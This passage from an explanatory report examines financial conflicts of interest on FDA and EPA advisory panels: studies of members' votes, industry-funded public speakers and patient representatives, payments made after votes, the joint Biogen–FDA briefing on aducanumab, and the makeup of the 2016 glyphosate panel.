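The FDA did not dispute Lurie's calculations but objected to his interpretation. He had treated every vote for a drug as a vote for the industry's interests. The FDA argued that a member with a stake in a rival company gains if the new drug fails, so a member who votes yes in that position is voting against their own financial interest. The FDA then commissioned a larger study from Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm.

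*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) combined Lurie's data with data from later drug meetings and from meetings on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, up to March 2008. Votes could be analyzed for 172 meetings, 74 of which came from Lurie's study, so the two sets of results are far from independent. The table gives the relative risk of voting for the product, with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk of 1.20 means that members with the tie were 20% more likely to vote yes than colleagues without one.

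| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39), 11 meetings | 0.85 (0.66–1.10), 39 meetings |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28), 18 meetings | 1.13 (0.98–1.29), 57 meetings |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17), 23 meetings | 1.07 (0.95–1.21), 71 meetings |

The estimates are in the same directions as before, but every interval in the larger study includes 1, the value for no difference. Members with competitor ties still cast more yes votes than expected in the simulation (95, against 82.5). Ackerley and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of members voting in favor of their own financial interests.

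The FDA was right that ties to a sponsor and ties to its rival need separate treatment, but its assumption that a rival always loses from an approval is less certain. Approval of one drug can hurt a competitor's sales, but it can also help a similar drug that the competitor is developing. Ackerley and colleagues counted members with ties to both sides in both groups, although they acknowledged that nobody could tell which vote would serve those members' interests.

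Removing the members with conflicts of interest changed seven of 139 results. Four decisions became ties, two ties became decisions, and one majority reversed. The reversal was on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, in May 2007. The committee had voted 9 to 6 that the vaccine's benefits would exceed its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

Unanimous votes also skewed this analysis. With them included, removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favorable to the product at 49 meetings and more favorable at 19. Excluding unanimous votes changed the counts to 19 and 18, leaving practically no sign of a pro-sponsor effect.

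### Ties to the sponsor alone

Five years later, the economist Pham-Kanter found an effect by grouping the ties differently in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). She assembled the votes of 1,379 drug committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Lurie had taken one question per meeting, but she used every question with usable data, which gave her 1,168 questions and 15,739 individual votes. Her model estimated how the odds of a vote for the sponsor varied with a member's ties, controlling for other factors.

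She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The first group's odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times those of members with no ties, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). If a member would otherwise have had a 50% chance of voting yes, that ratio makes it about 60%. For members with ties to both sides, the odds ratio was 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.48).

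The association was much stronger for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. They had 4.97 times the odds of voting for the sponsor (p = 0.005), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 83%. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release from The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, adds that members who owned a share of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone also tended to vote more favorably. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its rivals were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

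This could explain why the earlier studies found no bias toward sponsors. They grouped members who worked only for the sponsor with members who worked for many companies. If only the first group leans toward the sponsor, the lean is hard to see in the average. Dependence on one company is a plausible cause of the lean, since a consultant with several clients depends less on each and has reasons to want a reputation for fairness among them.

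The contrast is less certain than the two p-values make it look. The ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 are not very far apart, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the difference between them could be due to chance. The result for advisory boards is harder to dismiss, although a study that tests more kinds of financial tie is more likely to find a large effect for one of them by chance.

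### Why other studies disagree

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between members' financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict. When they used a broader measure of ties to drug companies, members with ties were less likely to support approval. Because the direction of the link depends on the measure, these results are a poor basis for any general claim that industry money buys votes.

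Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that votes depend on characteristics such as a member's level of expertise than that they depend on financial ties. After Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up. If the rules were meant to make panels more skeptical of sponsors, they seem to have done the reverse. However, the drugs under review also change from year to year, so the law may not explain the increase in approval votes.

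In an earlier report, the same two researchers argued that committees with conflicted members gave better advice. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes their finding that when these committees recommended a drug, the FDA's final decision and stock-market predictions were more likely to agree with the recommendation. Neither is a clean test of good advice, because the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides, and investors are trying to predict the agency's decision rather than judge whether the drug deserves approval. Gaffney's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (2015) reports the paper's more modest claim that conflicts have little practical effect on the outcomes of votes, which agrees with both Lurie and Ackerley.

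Studies of a single committee have even less data. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found no link between members' conflicts of interest and their votes, but its confidence intervals were wide enough to include a substantial effect.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviews 18 studies with quantitative data, found by searching three medical databases up to November 2024. The studies cover meetings from 1997 to 2022. The proportion of meetings at which a voting member had a conflict ranged from 15% to more than 70% across studies. Several studies suggested that conflicts became less common after the 2007 law. The evidence on votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association between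 members' conflicts and their votes. Members of the public who spoke at meetings were consistently more likely to favor the product if they had financial ties.

### A panel of eleven

Bias in individual members can be almost undetectable in the results of meetings. If 11 people vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting yes, the chance of a yes majority is also 50%. A financial tie might then raise the chance of voting yes to 63% for three of them. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.7, slightly more than Pham-Kanter's average for members tied only to the sponsor. Three is realistic because the panels in Ackerley's data averaged 12.4 members, and about a fifth of the members had a conflict.

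A majority needs six yes votes. For each way the three members with financial ties could vote, the table shows the chance that the other eight supply the remaining yes votes needed.

| Yes votes from the three | Chance | Needed from the other eight | Chance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 3 or more | 0.855 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 4 or more | 0.637 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 5 or more | 0.363 | 0.094 |
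| 0 | 0.051 | 6 or more | 0.145 | 0.007 |

The last column adds up to 0.596, so the chance of a majority rises from 50% to about 60%. That is a considerable advantage for a sponsor whose drug divides the experts.

Members don't split so evenly on most drugs. If each member has an 80% chance of voting yes, a majority votes yes 98.8% of the time. The same odds ratio raises that chance to 87% for the three members with financial ties, and the chance of a majority rises to 99.3%, a gain of half a percentage point for the sponsor. If only one meeting in ten were evenly balanced, a bias of this size would change about one recommendation in a hundred.

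The calculation also shows why Lurie's recount could find no changes even if the bias was real. Removing the three members with financial ties from the lopsided panel reverses the majority only 0.6% of the time and leaves the remaining eight evenly split 4.6% of the time. Over 43 such meetings, that would mean about two even splits and probably no reversals.

A recount is a poor test for bias because its result depends mainly on whether the vote was close. Removing three impartial members from the same lopsided panel still reverses the majority 0.6% of the time. On the evenly balanced panel, the majority reverses 6.6% of the time with the bias and 5.5% without it, and it would take a very large number of close votes to detect that difference.

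Members discuss the evidence before they vote, so a respected specialist with a financial tie might persuade colleagues who have none. A recount that removes only the specialist's own vote would not account for this influence. Lurie and Ackerley both checked whether panels with more conflicts were more favorable overall, and neither found a significant relationship at the usual 5% level.

### Money, opinion and expertise

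Even a clear difference in votes would not prove that money caused it. Companies choose their advisers and have good reason to pick people who already think well of their products. A cardiologist who believes in a new type of blood thinner may join the maker's advisory board because of that belief, and later vote for the drug for the same reason. Pham-Kanter's figure of 4.97 for advisory boards could partly reflect this selection. Excluding the cardiologist would still change the panel's balance of opinion, but it would not remove a vote that money had influenced.

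Members with financial ties may also vote differently because they understand the evidence better than their colleagues, since companies want advisers who know the field. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) tries to separate expertise from bias with a voting model that estimates each member's skill at judging a drug and any bias associated with a tie to the drug's sponsor or a competitor. In principle, the model can show that a member is both biased and worth having on the committee, which a simple comparison of yes votes cannot do.

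Screening also hides some of the effect. Members with the largest conflicts never vote, so every study measures only the ties that the FDA allowed. A finding of little bias among the remaining members could mean that money has little influence or that the screening works. It does not show what would happen if the FDA let everyone vote. Ackerley and colleagues also gave every tie the same weight, so a small consulting fee counted as much as a large shareholding. In their data, 83% of the consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less.

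### Payments after the vote

All of these studies counted ties that members had disclosed by the time they voted. In a 2018 investigation for Science, the journalist Charles Piller looked at payments made afterwards. He searched Open Payments, a federal database of drug companies' payments to doctors, for 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Between 2013 and 2016, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had endorsed or from competing firms. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000 and seven received more than $1 million.

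Disclosure before a meeting cannot reveal payments that no one has offered yet. The FDA told *Science* that members must report any prospective employer, but not payments they only anticipate. A member who expects a company to reward a favorable vote could therefore cast one without breaking any rule.

The investigation does not show that this happened. Piller did not report whether members who voted yes later received more than those who voted no, and every drug in his sample won approval. Companies want to hire the same people the FDA wants as advisers, and many of them would have attracted industry money without ever serving on a panel. Much of the money supported research rather than going to the doctors personally. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist, voted for AstraZeneca's blood thinner Brilinta in 2010, and the company later reported nearly $2 million in research payments associated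 with him. He said this money went to Duke University for a large study whose data monitoring committee he chaired. He did receive more than $200,000 from AstraZeneca and competing firms for travel, honoraria and consulting, and said no expectation of payment had influenced his vote.

Piller's other finding is a more direct problem for the voting studies. He checked the journal articles of the 17 physicians with the largest later payments for disclosures of industry support around the time of their meetings. Eleven had received support from competitors of a drug they reviewed, and five of those had also received support from the drug's maker. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties or issued waivers for them. The members may have left these ties off their forms, or the agency may have seen them and decided they did not matter. When Science asked for the forms of two advisers, the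 FDA said it could not find them, and it refused to release a third adviser's on privacy grounds.

If such gaps are common, researchers classed some members with ties as having none. That would make the two groups' votes look more alike, so the studies could be underestimating the effect of ties. Pham-Kanter told Science that she wanted research on how often payments go undisclosed, to help decide whether the FDA should verify what members report.

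Payments made after advisers serve would need a different rule. Some medical organizations ask the doctors who write their treatment guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, who ran the FDA in the 1990s, thought a similar ban for its advisers was worth discussing, even though the agency could lose some experts. Piller's figures give a rough idea of how many advisers a ban might affect. Of 118 advisers, 71 took $800 or more from drug companies after serving and 47 took less. The 118 included 11 federal scientists, who could almost never accept such money.

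## Speakers and lay representatives funded by industry

Patients, consumer advocates and an industry employee may sit with the scientists at an FDA committee meeting, and members of the public speak at an open hearing. Drug companies pay for some of these people's travel to the meeting and fund many of the organizations they belong to. The public usually learns less about these ties than about the scientists' shareholdings and consulting fees.

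### Who votes and who must disclose

A patient representative has the condition under discussion or cares for someone who does. According to the FDA, these representatives vote on drugs and biological products but not on medical devices. Consumer representatives speak for the general public and keep in touch with consumer organizations, and they also vote as members of drug committees. Both kinds of representative are special government employees, so they fill in the same confidential form as the scientists.

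The industry representative votes only on procedural matters, such as approving the minutes. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the representative to represent the whole industry and not to argue for an employer's position. If a matter affects the employer, the representative must tell the committee but need not leave the room. Under a companion rule, available from LegalFix, federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the industry interests these members represent, because the FDA appoints them as nonvoting members specifically to represent those interests.

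The FDA sometimes invites guest speakers to present research. They must report their interests to the agency, but GAO found that the agency can let them speak without a formal waiver.

Members of the public face the loosest rules. Under FDA guidance (2013), a meeting must include at least 60 minutes for them to speak, unless they finish sooner. Each speaker usually gets five to ten minutes, and the agency may hold a lottery if too many people apply. The sponsor cannot use this time because it gives its own presentation, but people whose travel it paid for can. The chair opens the hearing by encouraging speakers to disclose any financial interests and telling them they may still speak if they choose not to. Committee members can question speakers about their testimony but should not press them about their financial interests.

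| Person | Votes on the product | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient representative | Yes for drugs and biological products, no for devices | Interests related to the meeting, on a confidential form |
| Consumer representative | Yes on drug committees | The same |
| Industry representative | No | Whether the matter affects their employer |
| Invited guest speaker | No | Interests related to the meeting, on a form for guests |
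| Public speaker | No | Nothing |

Many public speakers voluntarily state whether they have financial interests. GAO counted 137 public presentations at 17 meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025, and 109 included such a statement. Most of those speakers said they had no financial interests. Nobody checks these statements, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute, describes earlier research that found speakers at one of the same committees often failed to disclose significant conflicts. Reminders from the chair seem to help. In older data from Public Citizen, 72% of speakers disclosed a conflict when the chair had announced the need for disclosure, compared with 58% when the chair had not.

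### What the public speakers say

The largest recent study of these hearings covers 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023. Leah Rand and her colleagues read the minutes and transcripts and classified 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people. *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Rand works, reports that 82% of speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest. Patients and family members gave 48% of the testimonies, clinicians 21%, public health advocates 13% and patient advocates 10%.

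Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who did not. Support varied much more by type of speaker. Among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, often through a clinical trial, 99% supported approval. Public health advocates came from groups not devoted to a particular disease, and 72% of their testimonies did not support approval.

Earlier studies appear to have found a much stronger link with money. In the systematic review by Gentilini and colleagues, speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favorably. Part of the difference arises because the review compares odds rather than probabilities. If 87% of speakers with ties and 78% of the others support a drug, which roughly fits Rand's totals, those with ties are about 11% more likely to support it but have nearly twice the odds of doing so.

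Small samples may explain some of the remaining gap. At meetings of the cardiovascular and renal drugs committee between 2009 and 2019, 30 of the 35 speakers who disclosed a tie spoke in favor of the drug, as did 29 of the 53 others. The odds ratio is about 5, but with so few speakers the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 14.8. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is well established.

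Gentilini and colleagues found no sign that conflicts among speakers declined after the 2007 law, whose limit on waivers applied only to members.

### Whether patients would have supported the drug anyway

These studies count travel paid for by a sponsor as a conflict of interest. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025), Rand said that 44% of patients and family members disclosed a conflict, and that most of these were for travel. Few patients can afford to come to suburban Maryland on a working day, so the sponsor flies some of them in. Her team accepted speakers' own descriptions of their conflicts and did not try to judge how serious each one was.

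Paying for travel probably changes few of these patients' minds, because someone who believes a trial drug has kept them alive would want it approved anyway. The 99% figure also leaves almost no room for money to make a difference within that group. Unless nearly all of its members had ties, those without ties must also have been nearly unanimous.

Industry money can still affect which patients speak. A company has good reason to fly in a patient who did well on its drug, but no reason to fly in one who stopped taking it because of side effects. Rand asks whether people with bad experiences are missing from the hearings, and a 99% approval rate makes that very likely, since hardly any drug suits 99% of the people who take it. A committee could hear a dozen sincere, accurate accounts and still get a false impression of how patients in general fared. Disclosing who paid for the speakers does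 not correct this, because the committee still learns nothing about the patients who did not attend.

None of this shows that testimony changes votes. Rand did not design her study to test that, and she points out that committees and the FDA weigh much other evidence. Her team is now interviewing committee members about how they interpret what patients tell them.

Droxidopa, a drug for a form of low blood pressure, shows how hard it is to tell whether industry-funded speakers influence a committee's vote. In 2012, ten members of the public spoke to the cardiovascular committee, all in favor of the drug, and seven of the committee's 13 members voted yes. When the drug came back in 2014, 17 of 18 speakers supported it, 13 speakers disclosed financial ties, and the vote was 16 to 1. But the company had also brought results from a further trial. Between 2009 and 2019, the committee heard from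 the public at 20 meetings. It supported the product at eight of the 13 where a speaker disclosed a financial tie and at three of the other seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

Some critics would go further than disclosure and ban speakers who take industry money. The idea came up after the FDA's 2015 approval of flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women that the agency had twice rejected. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that a complete ban would be difficult both legally and in practice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act gives interested people a right to appear before committees or file statements, subject to reasonable rules, and a ban might also violate the First Amendment. Rand and her colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure and checks against payment databases and tax filings. They also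 recommend efforts to hear from a wider range of people, the only one of these measures that would bring in the missing patients.

### Representatives whose groups take industry money

Patient and consumer representatives have more influence than public speakers because they join the discussion and vote. Few of them have direct financial ties to drug companies, but many help run advocacy organizations that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) measured how common these indirect ties are. Kanter published the 2014 study of members' votes as Genevieve Pham-Kanter.

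The researchers took the rosters and transcripts of 234 voting meetings of 12 drug committees between 2013 and 2022, and searched online for each representative's other affiliations. They counted an affiliation only if the person held a leadership role or was repeatedly active in the group that year; attending an annual event or giving money was not enough. They then looked for drug companies among the group's donors in the same year.

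At 38% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from a drug company. At 25 meetings (10.7%), the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Among representatives with an affiliation, 51% of the patient representatives and 74% of the consumer representatives held positions such as founder, executive director or board member in their groups.

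The results varied widely by committee. Patient representatives with ties to groups funded by drug companies attended 53% of the cardiovascular committee's meetings and none of the dermatologic and ophthalmic committee's. For consumer representatives, the share reached 89% on the nervous system drugs committee. But only 39 people filled the consumer role at 224 meetings, so the 89% figure may reflect one or two individuals and is weak evidence of how the FDA fills consumer seats in general.

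The totals are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company donors if they could not find a list, and they did not count device companies. But they also counted a group that received a small donation the same as one that depended on the industry, though a tie to a dependent group matters far more. An earlier survey they cite found that 12% of patient organizations got more than half their funding from industry.

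These connections often went unmentioned at the meetings. The FDA may have known about some of them, since its 2016 draft guidance treats active participation in a group with financial links to the sponsor as an appearance issue, which members must report. But the section of the form for such issues, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not specifically mention advocacy groups, so a busy volunteer could easily miss it.

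Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to revise the form and publish the authorizations it grants to members who may appear to have a conflict of interest. Revising the form would be easy, but the FDA may not be able to publish the authorizations. Its officials told GAO that government-wide ethics regulations generally prohibit doing so.

The study did not examine how the representatives voted. In the university's announcement of the study, *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman 2026), Kanter calls it "reasonable to question" whether these relationships affect patient representatives' votes. As with public speakers, the representatives may have held their opinions before any industry funding. A parent who founds a charity for a rare disease would probably lean toward approval even without a drug company's donation.

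A single vote also rarely decides a meeting. On a panel of 11, it does so only when the other ten members split five to five. If each of them independently has a 50% chance of voting yes, that happens 25% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, 2.6% of the time. So even if sponsors' donations had changed one vote at each of the 25 meetings, they would have reversed roughly one to six results in ten years. This estimate leaves out a patient's ability to persuade other panel members by describing the disease with an authority that no statistician has.

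Consumer groups complain instead that consumer seats often go to people who are not consumer advocates. In a letter to the FDA, the Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition (2023) cited a consumer representative who was the lead medical writer at a company serving drug manufacturers. *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* (Sutter, 2024) reports that several speakers at an FDA listening session raised the same problem and said that many other consumer seats were empty. In Rand's study, general public health groups mostly withheld support from drugs that patients overwhelmingly wanted, so giving a consumer seat to a patient advocate may remove the one lay member likely to be skeptical.

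### The 2025 limit on industry employees

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as members of its committees where the law allowed their exclusion. The FDA presented the change as a way to restore public trust. Makary argued that scientific evaluation of products should be independent, and called having industry employees as official members "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". Employees could still attend and speak at meetings, and the agency could make rare exceptions for expertise available nowhere else. The FDA also promised patients and caregivers a larger role.

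The policy changed less than it seemed to, because industry representatives already had no vote and a 1997 law requires them on many committees. pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees* predicted a small effect because the law protects most of the seats. The law's reach is open to interpretation. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Kanter said that the requirement had been read as applying to newly created committees, and guessed that the FDA might remove representatives from those that existed before 1997. Pink Sheet reported at the time that the agency had added representatives to its older drug and biologics committees voluntarily, to respect the spirit of the law.

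Removing industry representatives can deprive a panel of practical advice. Kanter told BioSpace that they can explain when a recommendation is impractical, for instance because of manufacturing or supply problems, while the sponsor generally cannot raise such points unless a member asks. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said that other panelists often value this perspective, though he conceded that seeing industry employees on a panel is jarring. Kanter supported Makary's attention to industry influence but thought the harder problem was the scientific members' own ties, which the policy did not address.

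The year after the promise to elevate patients, Kanter and Mankowitz found that the FDA has no procedure for telling the public when a sponsor funds a patient representative's organization. This complicates the promise, since patient representatives on drug committees, unlike industry representatives, have a vote.

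## Evidence supplied by the companies under review

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that the FDA's committees discuss, and pesticide makers pay for most of the safety tests that the EPA uses to review their products. Committee members rarely see the original data. They rely on the agency to check the company's work and describe it fairly, and many of the rules for how agencies do this were introduced after a scandal.

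### From the company to the committee

A sponsor designs and runs its own trials, often after asking the FDA for advice. Its application must include the data on each patient as well as the company's analysis, which is more than many other countries' regulators have routinely asked for. FDA physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists can therefore rerun the sponsor's calculations and try different ones.

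When the FDA consults a committee, the members normally get two briefing documents, one from the sponsor and one from the agency's reviewers. The documents summarize the results on safety and effectiveness, the side effects and the statistical methods. The FDA usually posts both online at least two business days before the meeting. At the meeting, each side gives a presentation and takes questions.

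The EPA has more control over how companies test pesticides. Its regulations list the studies a company must submit, such as two-year cancer studies in rats and mice, and its guidelines cover the number of animals and which organs to examine. The company hires a laboratory and sends the full reports to the EPA, whose scientists evaluate each study alongside published research. When the agency wants outside advice, it sends the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel charge questions and its own issue paper, which often includes a proposed conclusion. The panel has seven permanent members and draws extra scientists from a larger pool.

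Members of these committees can read published research, question the company's and the agency's scientists in public, and ask agency staff for more analysis. They cannot inspect a laboratory, commission a study or order a company to hand over data. Members of FDA committees do not normally get the patient data, and few could analyze it in the time they have.

### How the safeguards came about

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest contract testing laboratories in the United States. In 1976 an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Inspectors then found that staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones partway through studies. Technicians had marked some dead rats "TBD", for "too badly decomposed" to examine. The EPA later judged most of the laboratory's key pesticide studies invalid,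 and companies had to repeat many of them, including some on the weedkiller glyphosate. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former officials of fraud.

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1978, and the EPA issued its own in 1983. Each study must have a written protocol and a director responsible for the study. A quality assurance unit, whose staff do not work on the study, checks that the laboratory follows the protocol. The laboratory must keep its raw data and specimens and let government inspectors examine them. These rules make invented data much easier to spot, but a study can comply with all of them and still be too small to detect the harm in question.

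They also do nothing about honest studies that a company does not disclose. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of withholding trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and teenagers. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing. Leading medical journals soon refused to publish trials that had not been publicly registered at the start, and in 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials and post the results. Registration lets outsiders notice when a company fails to report a trial or changes the outcome it set out to measure.

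In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published record. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. They had reported only three of the other 36 as failures. The FDA had received the results of all 74, so its committees could in principle be much better informed than a doctor who relied on journals.

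The agency's power to check the original records matters just as much. In 1980 FDA reviewers reexamined individual deaths in a trial of Anturane, a gout drug that its maker wanted to sell for preventing sudden death after a heart attack. The published results were impressive, but the reviewers found that the researchers had classified causes of death inconsistently and excluded some deaths after the fact, in ways that favored the drug. The FDA refused to approve the new use.

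FDA inspectors visit few trial sites, about 1% between 2000 and 2005 by a government estimate. Even when they find problems, the advisory committee may not hear about them. In 2002 inspectors found serious problems at the clinic that had enrolled the most patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, where the doctor had made up data. The FDA presented the trial to its advisory committee in January 2003 without mentioning the problems, and the members voted 11 to 1 for approval. Officials later said they could not discuss an open investigation, but they could still have kept the trial out of the meeting.

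### The joint briefing document on aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped Study 301 and Study 302, two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, after an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. The trials had the same design. When Biogen analyzed the fuller data collected up to that point, Study 302 looked like a success. Patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on a placebo. In Study 301, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on the placebo.

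The FDA and Biogen agreed in June 2019 to investigate the discrepancy together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the next year. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and emails, and it left Biogen to write up the working meetings. The health department's inspector general found only five meetings from that year documented in the FDA's file on the drug (*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

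The proposed explanation for the conflicting results was dosing. Carriers of the gene variant APOE ε4 had a higher but manageable risk of a side effect visible on brain scans, so the trials at first gave them a lower dose. Study 301 was further along when Biogen later allowed carriers the full dose, so fewer of its carriers received a long course at that dose. The House committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA records, describes how the agency's neurology reviewers tested this explanation. They matched patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses with similar patients on the placebo and found comparable benefits in both trials.

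This kind of analysis gives up the main advantage of a randomized trial. Patients who complete a long run of infusions may differ from those who don't in ways that affect how fast they decline, and matching can correct only for measured differences. Among patients with an intermediate number of full doses, the two trials still disagreed.

The FDA's statisticians raised further objections with an internal council in the spring of 2021. After the dosing change, the low dose in Study 302 appeared to work better than the high dose. Patients without the gene variant had been eligible for the high dose throughout, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. The amount of amyloid plaque (the protein deposits the drug removes) a patient lost also had little or no correlation with how that patient fared. The agency's clinical pharmacologists replied that a correlation can be weak among individuals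 even when it is strong across groups.

This disagreement was well established before the committee met. In September 2019 the statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, told colleagues in his office that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. Nobody from the neurology team attended the meeting. The next month the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed toward full approval. According to Massie, the neurology division stopped inviting the statisticians to its working meetings with Biogen once the analysis turned to why Study 301 had failed.

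For the committee's meeting in November 2020, the FDA's neuroscience office decided to write a single briefing document with Biogen. The agency's cancer office had started doing this in 2019 to cut repetition, and Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* notes that the office's director, Richard Pazdur, wanted to make joint documents standard for the cancer drugs committee. But the cancer office's staff told the FDA's internal reviewers that they would hesitate to use a joint document when the agency's scientists disagreed.

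Joint drafting gave Biogen an advance look at the FDA's responses to its arguments. In October 2020 FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-written paragraph into the company's section, where readers would have taken it for Biogen's own. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due. Their superiors insisted on including Massie's separate review, which became the last appendix and started on page 246 of more than 300.

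Some committee members complained that they could not easily tell the FDA's view from Biogen's (Oakes, *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, 2020). Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, called the presentation of the evidence "terrifically one-sided". At least three members thanked Massie for his work. None of the 11 members accepted Study 302 as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, but the FDA approved the drug the following year.

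The joint document therefore failed to persuade this committee, largely because of the older safeguards. The FDA had the patient data and a statistician with the authority to analyze it, and his managers made sure the committee members could read his conclusions. A less experienced panel, or one that skipped the appendices, might have taken the document's favorable opening as the agency's settled view.

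*Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* argues that Massie's review got several key inferences wrong and that journalists and later papers repeated the mistakes. The article also faults the neurology reviewers for playing down the failed trial. If both reviews had errors, the committee needed to see them side by side, and the joint document made that harder.

The FDA's internal review, completed in May 2021, found nothing improper in the agency's contacts with Biogen, given the need for an Alzheimer's treatment. But it concluded that the joint document was inappropriate in this case and recommended such documents only when the FDA has a unified view of the data. The House staff were more critical, pointing out that the agency had agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analysis needed to tell whether the results were promising.

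Public Citizen (2020), whose complaint prompted the internal review, wanted a stricter separation. It proposed that other staff review the application when FDA staff have worked this closely with a sponsor. New reviewers would have less of a stake in the earlier advice, but they would have to learn complicated data from scratch while patients waited.

Some FDA practices have improved. At a later meeting on tofersen, another Biogen drug, the FDA's presentations included the differing views of its statisticians and pharmacologists, according to *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* in Pink Sheet. In May 2026, HHS OIG recorded that the FDA had carried out OIG's recommendation to document meetings with sponsors properly.

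### The glyphosate panel

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In a 2016 issue paper, the EPA instead proposed that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its risk assessment, and it asked the FIFRA panel to review that conclusion.

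The two agencies had looked at partly different evidence, because IARC considers only publicly available studies, while the EPA also counted unpublished studies that companies had submitted. They were also answering different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and the EPA asks whether it is likely to at realistic doses.

The EPA's glyphosate panel was due to meet in October 2016. The *FIFRA SAP Panel Roster for Glyphosate Review* (2016), which the EPA issued two weeks earlier, included Peter Infante, an epidemiologist who had spent 24 years at the federal workplace safety agency and now ran a consulting firm. CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade association, wrote to the EPA that his "patent biases" should disqualify him. It also asked the agency to confirm that another panelist, the statistician Kenneth Portier, had not already made up his mind, but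 did not ask for his removal.

The EPA postponed the meeting until December. By mid-November it had dropped Infante and added four members. Agri-Pulse's *EPA reconfigures, reschedules glyphosate panel* (2016) described the change as adding expertise in epidemiology, which explains the additions but not why the EPA dropped Infante, an epidemiologist. Anyone may object to a panelist, and it is reasonable to ask a scientist who has prejudged the question to step aside. But a company's trade association has far more reason and money than most people to investigate panelists, so objections will tend to come from industry.

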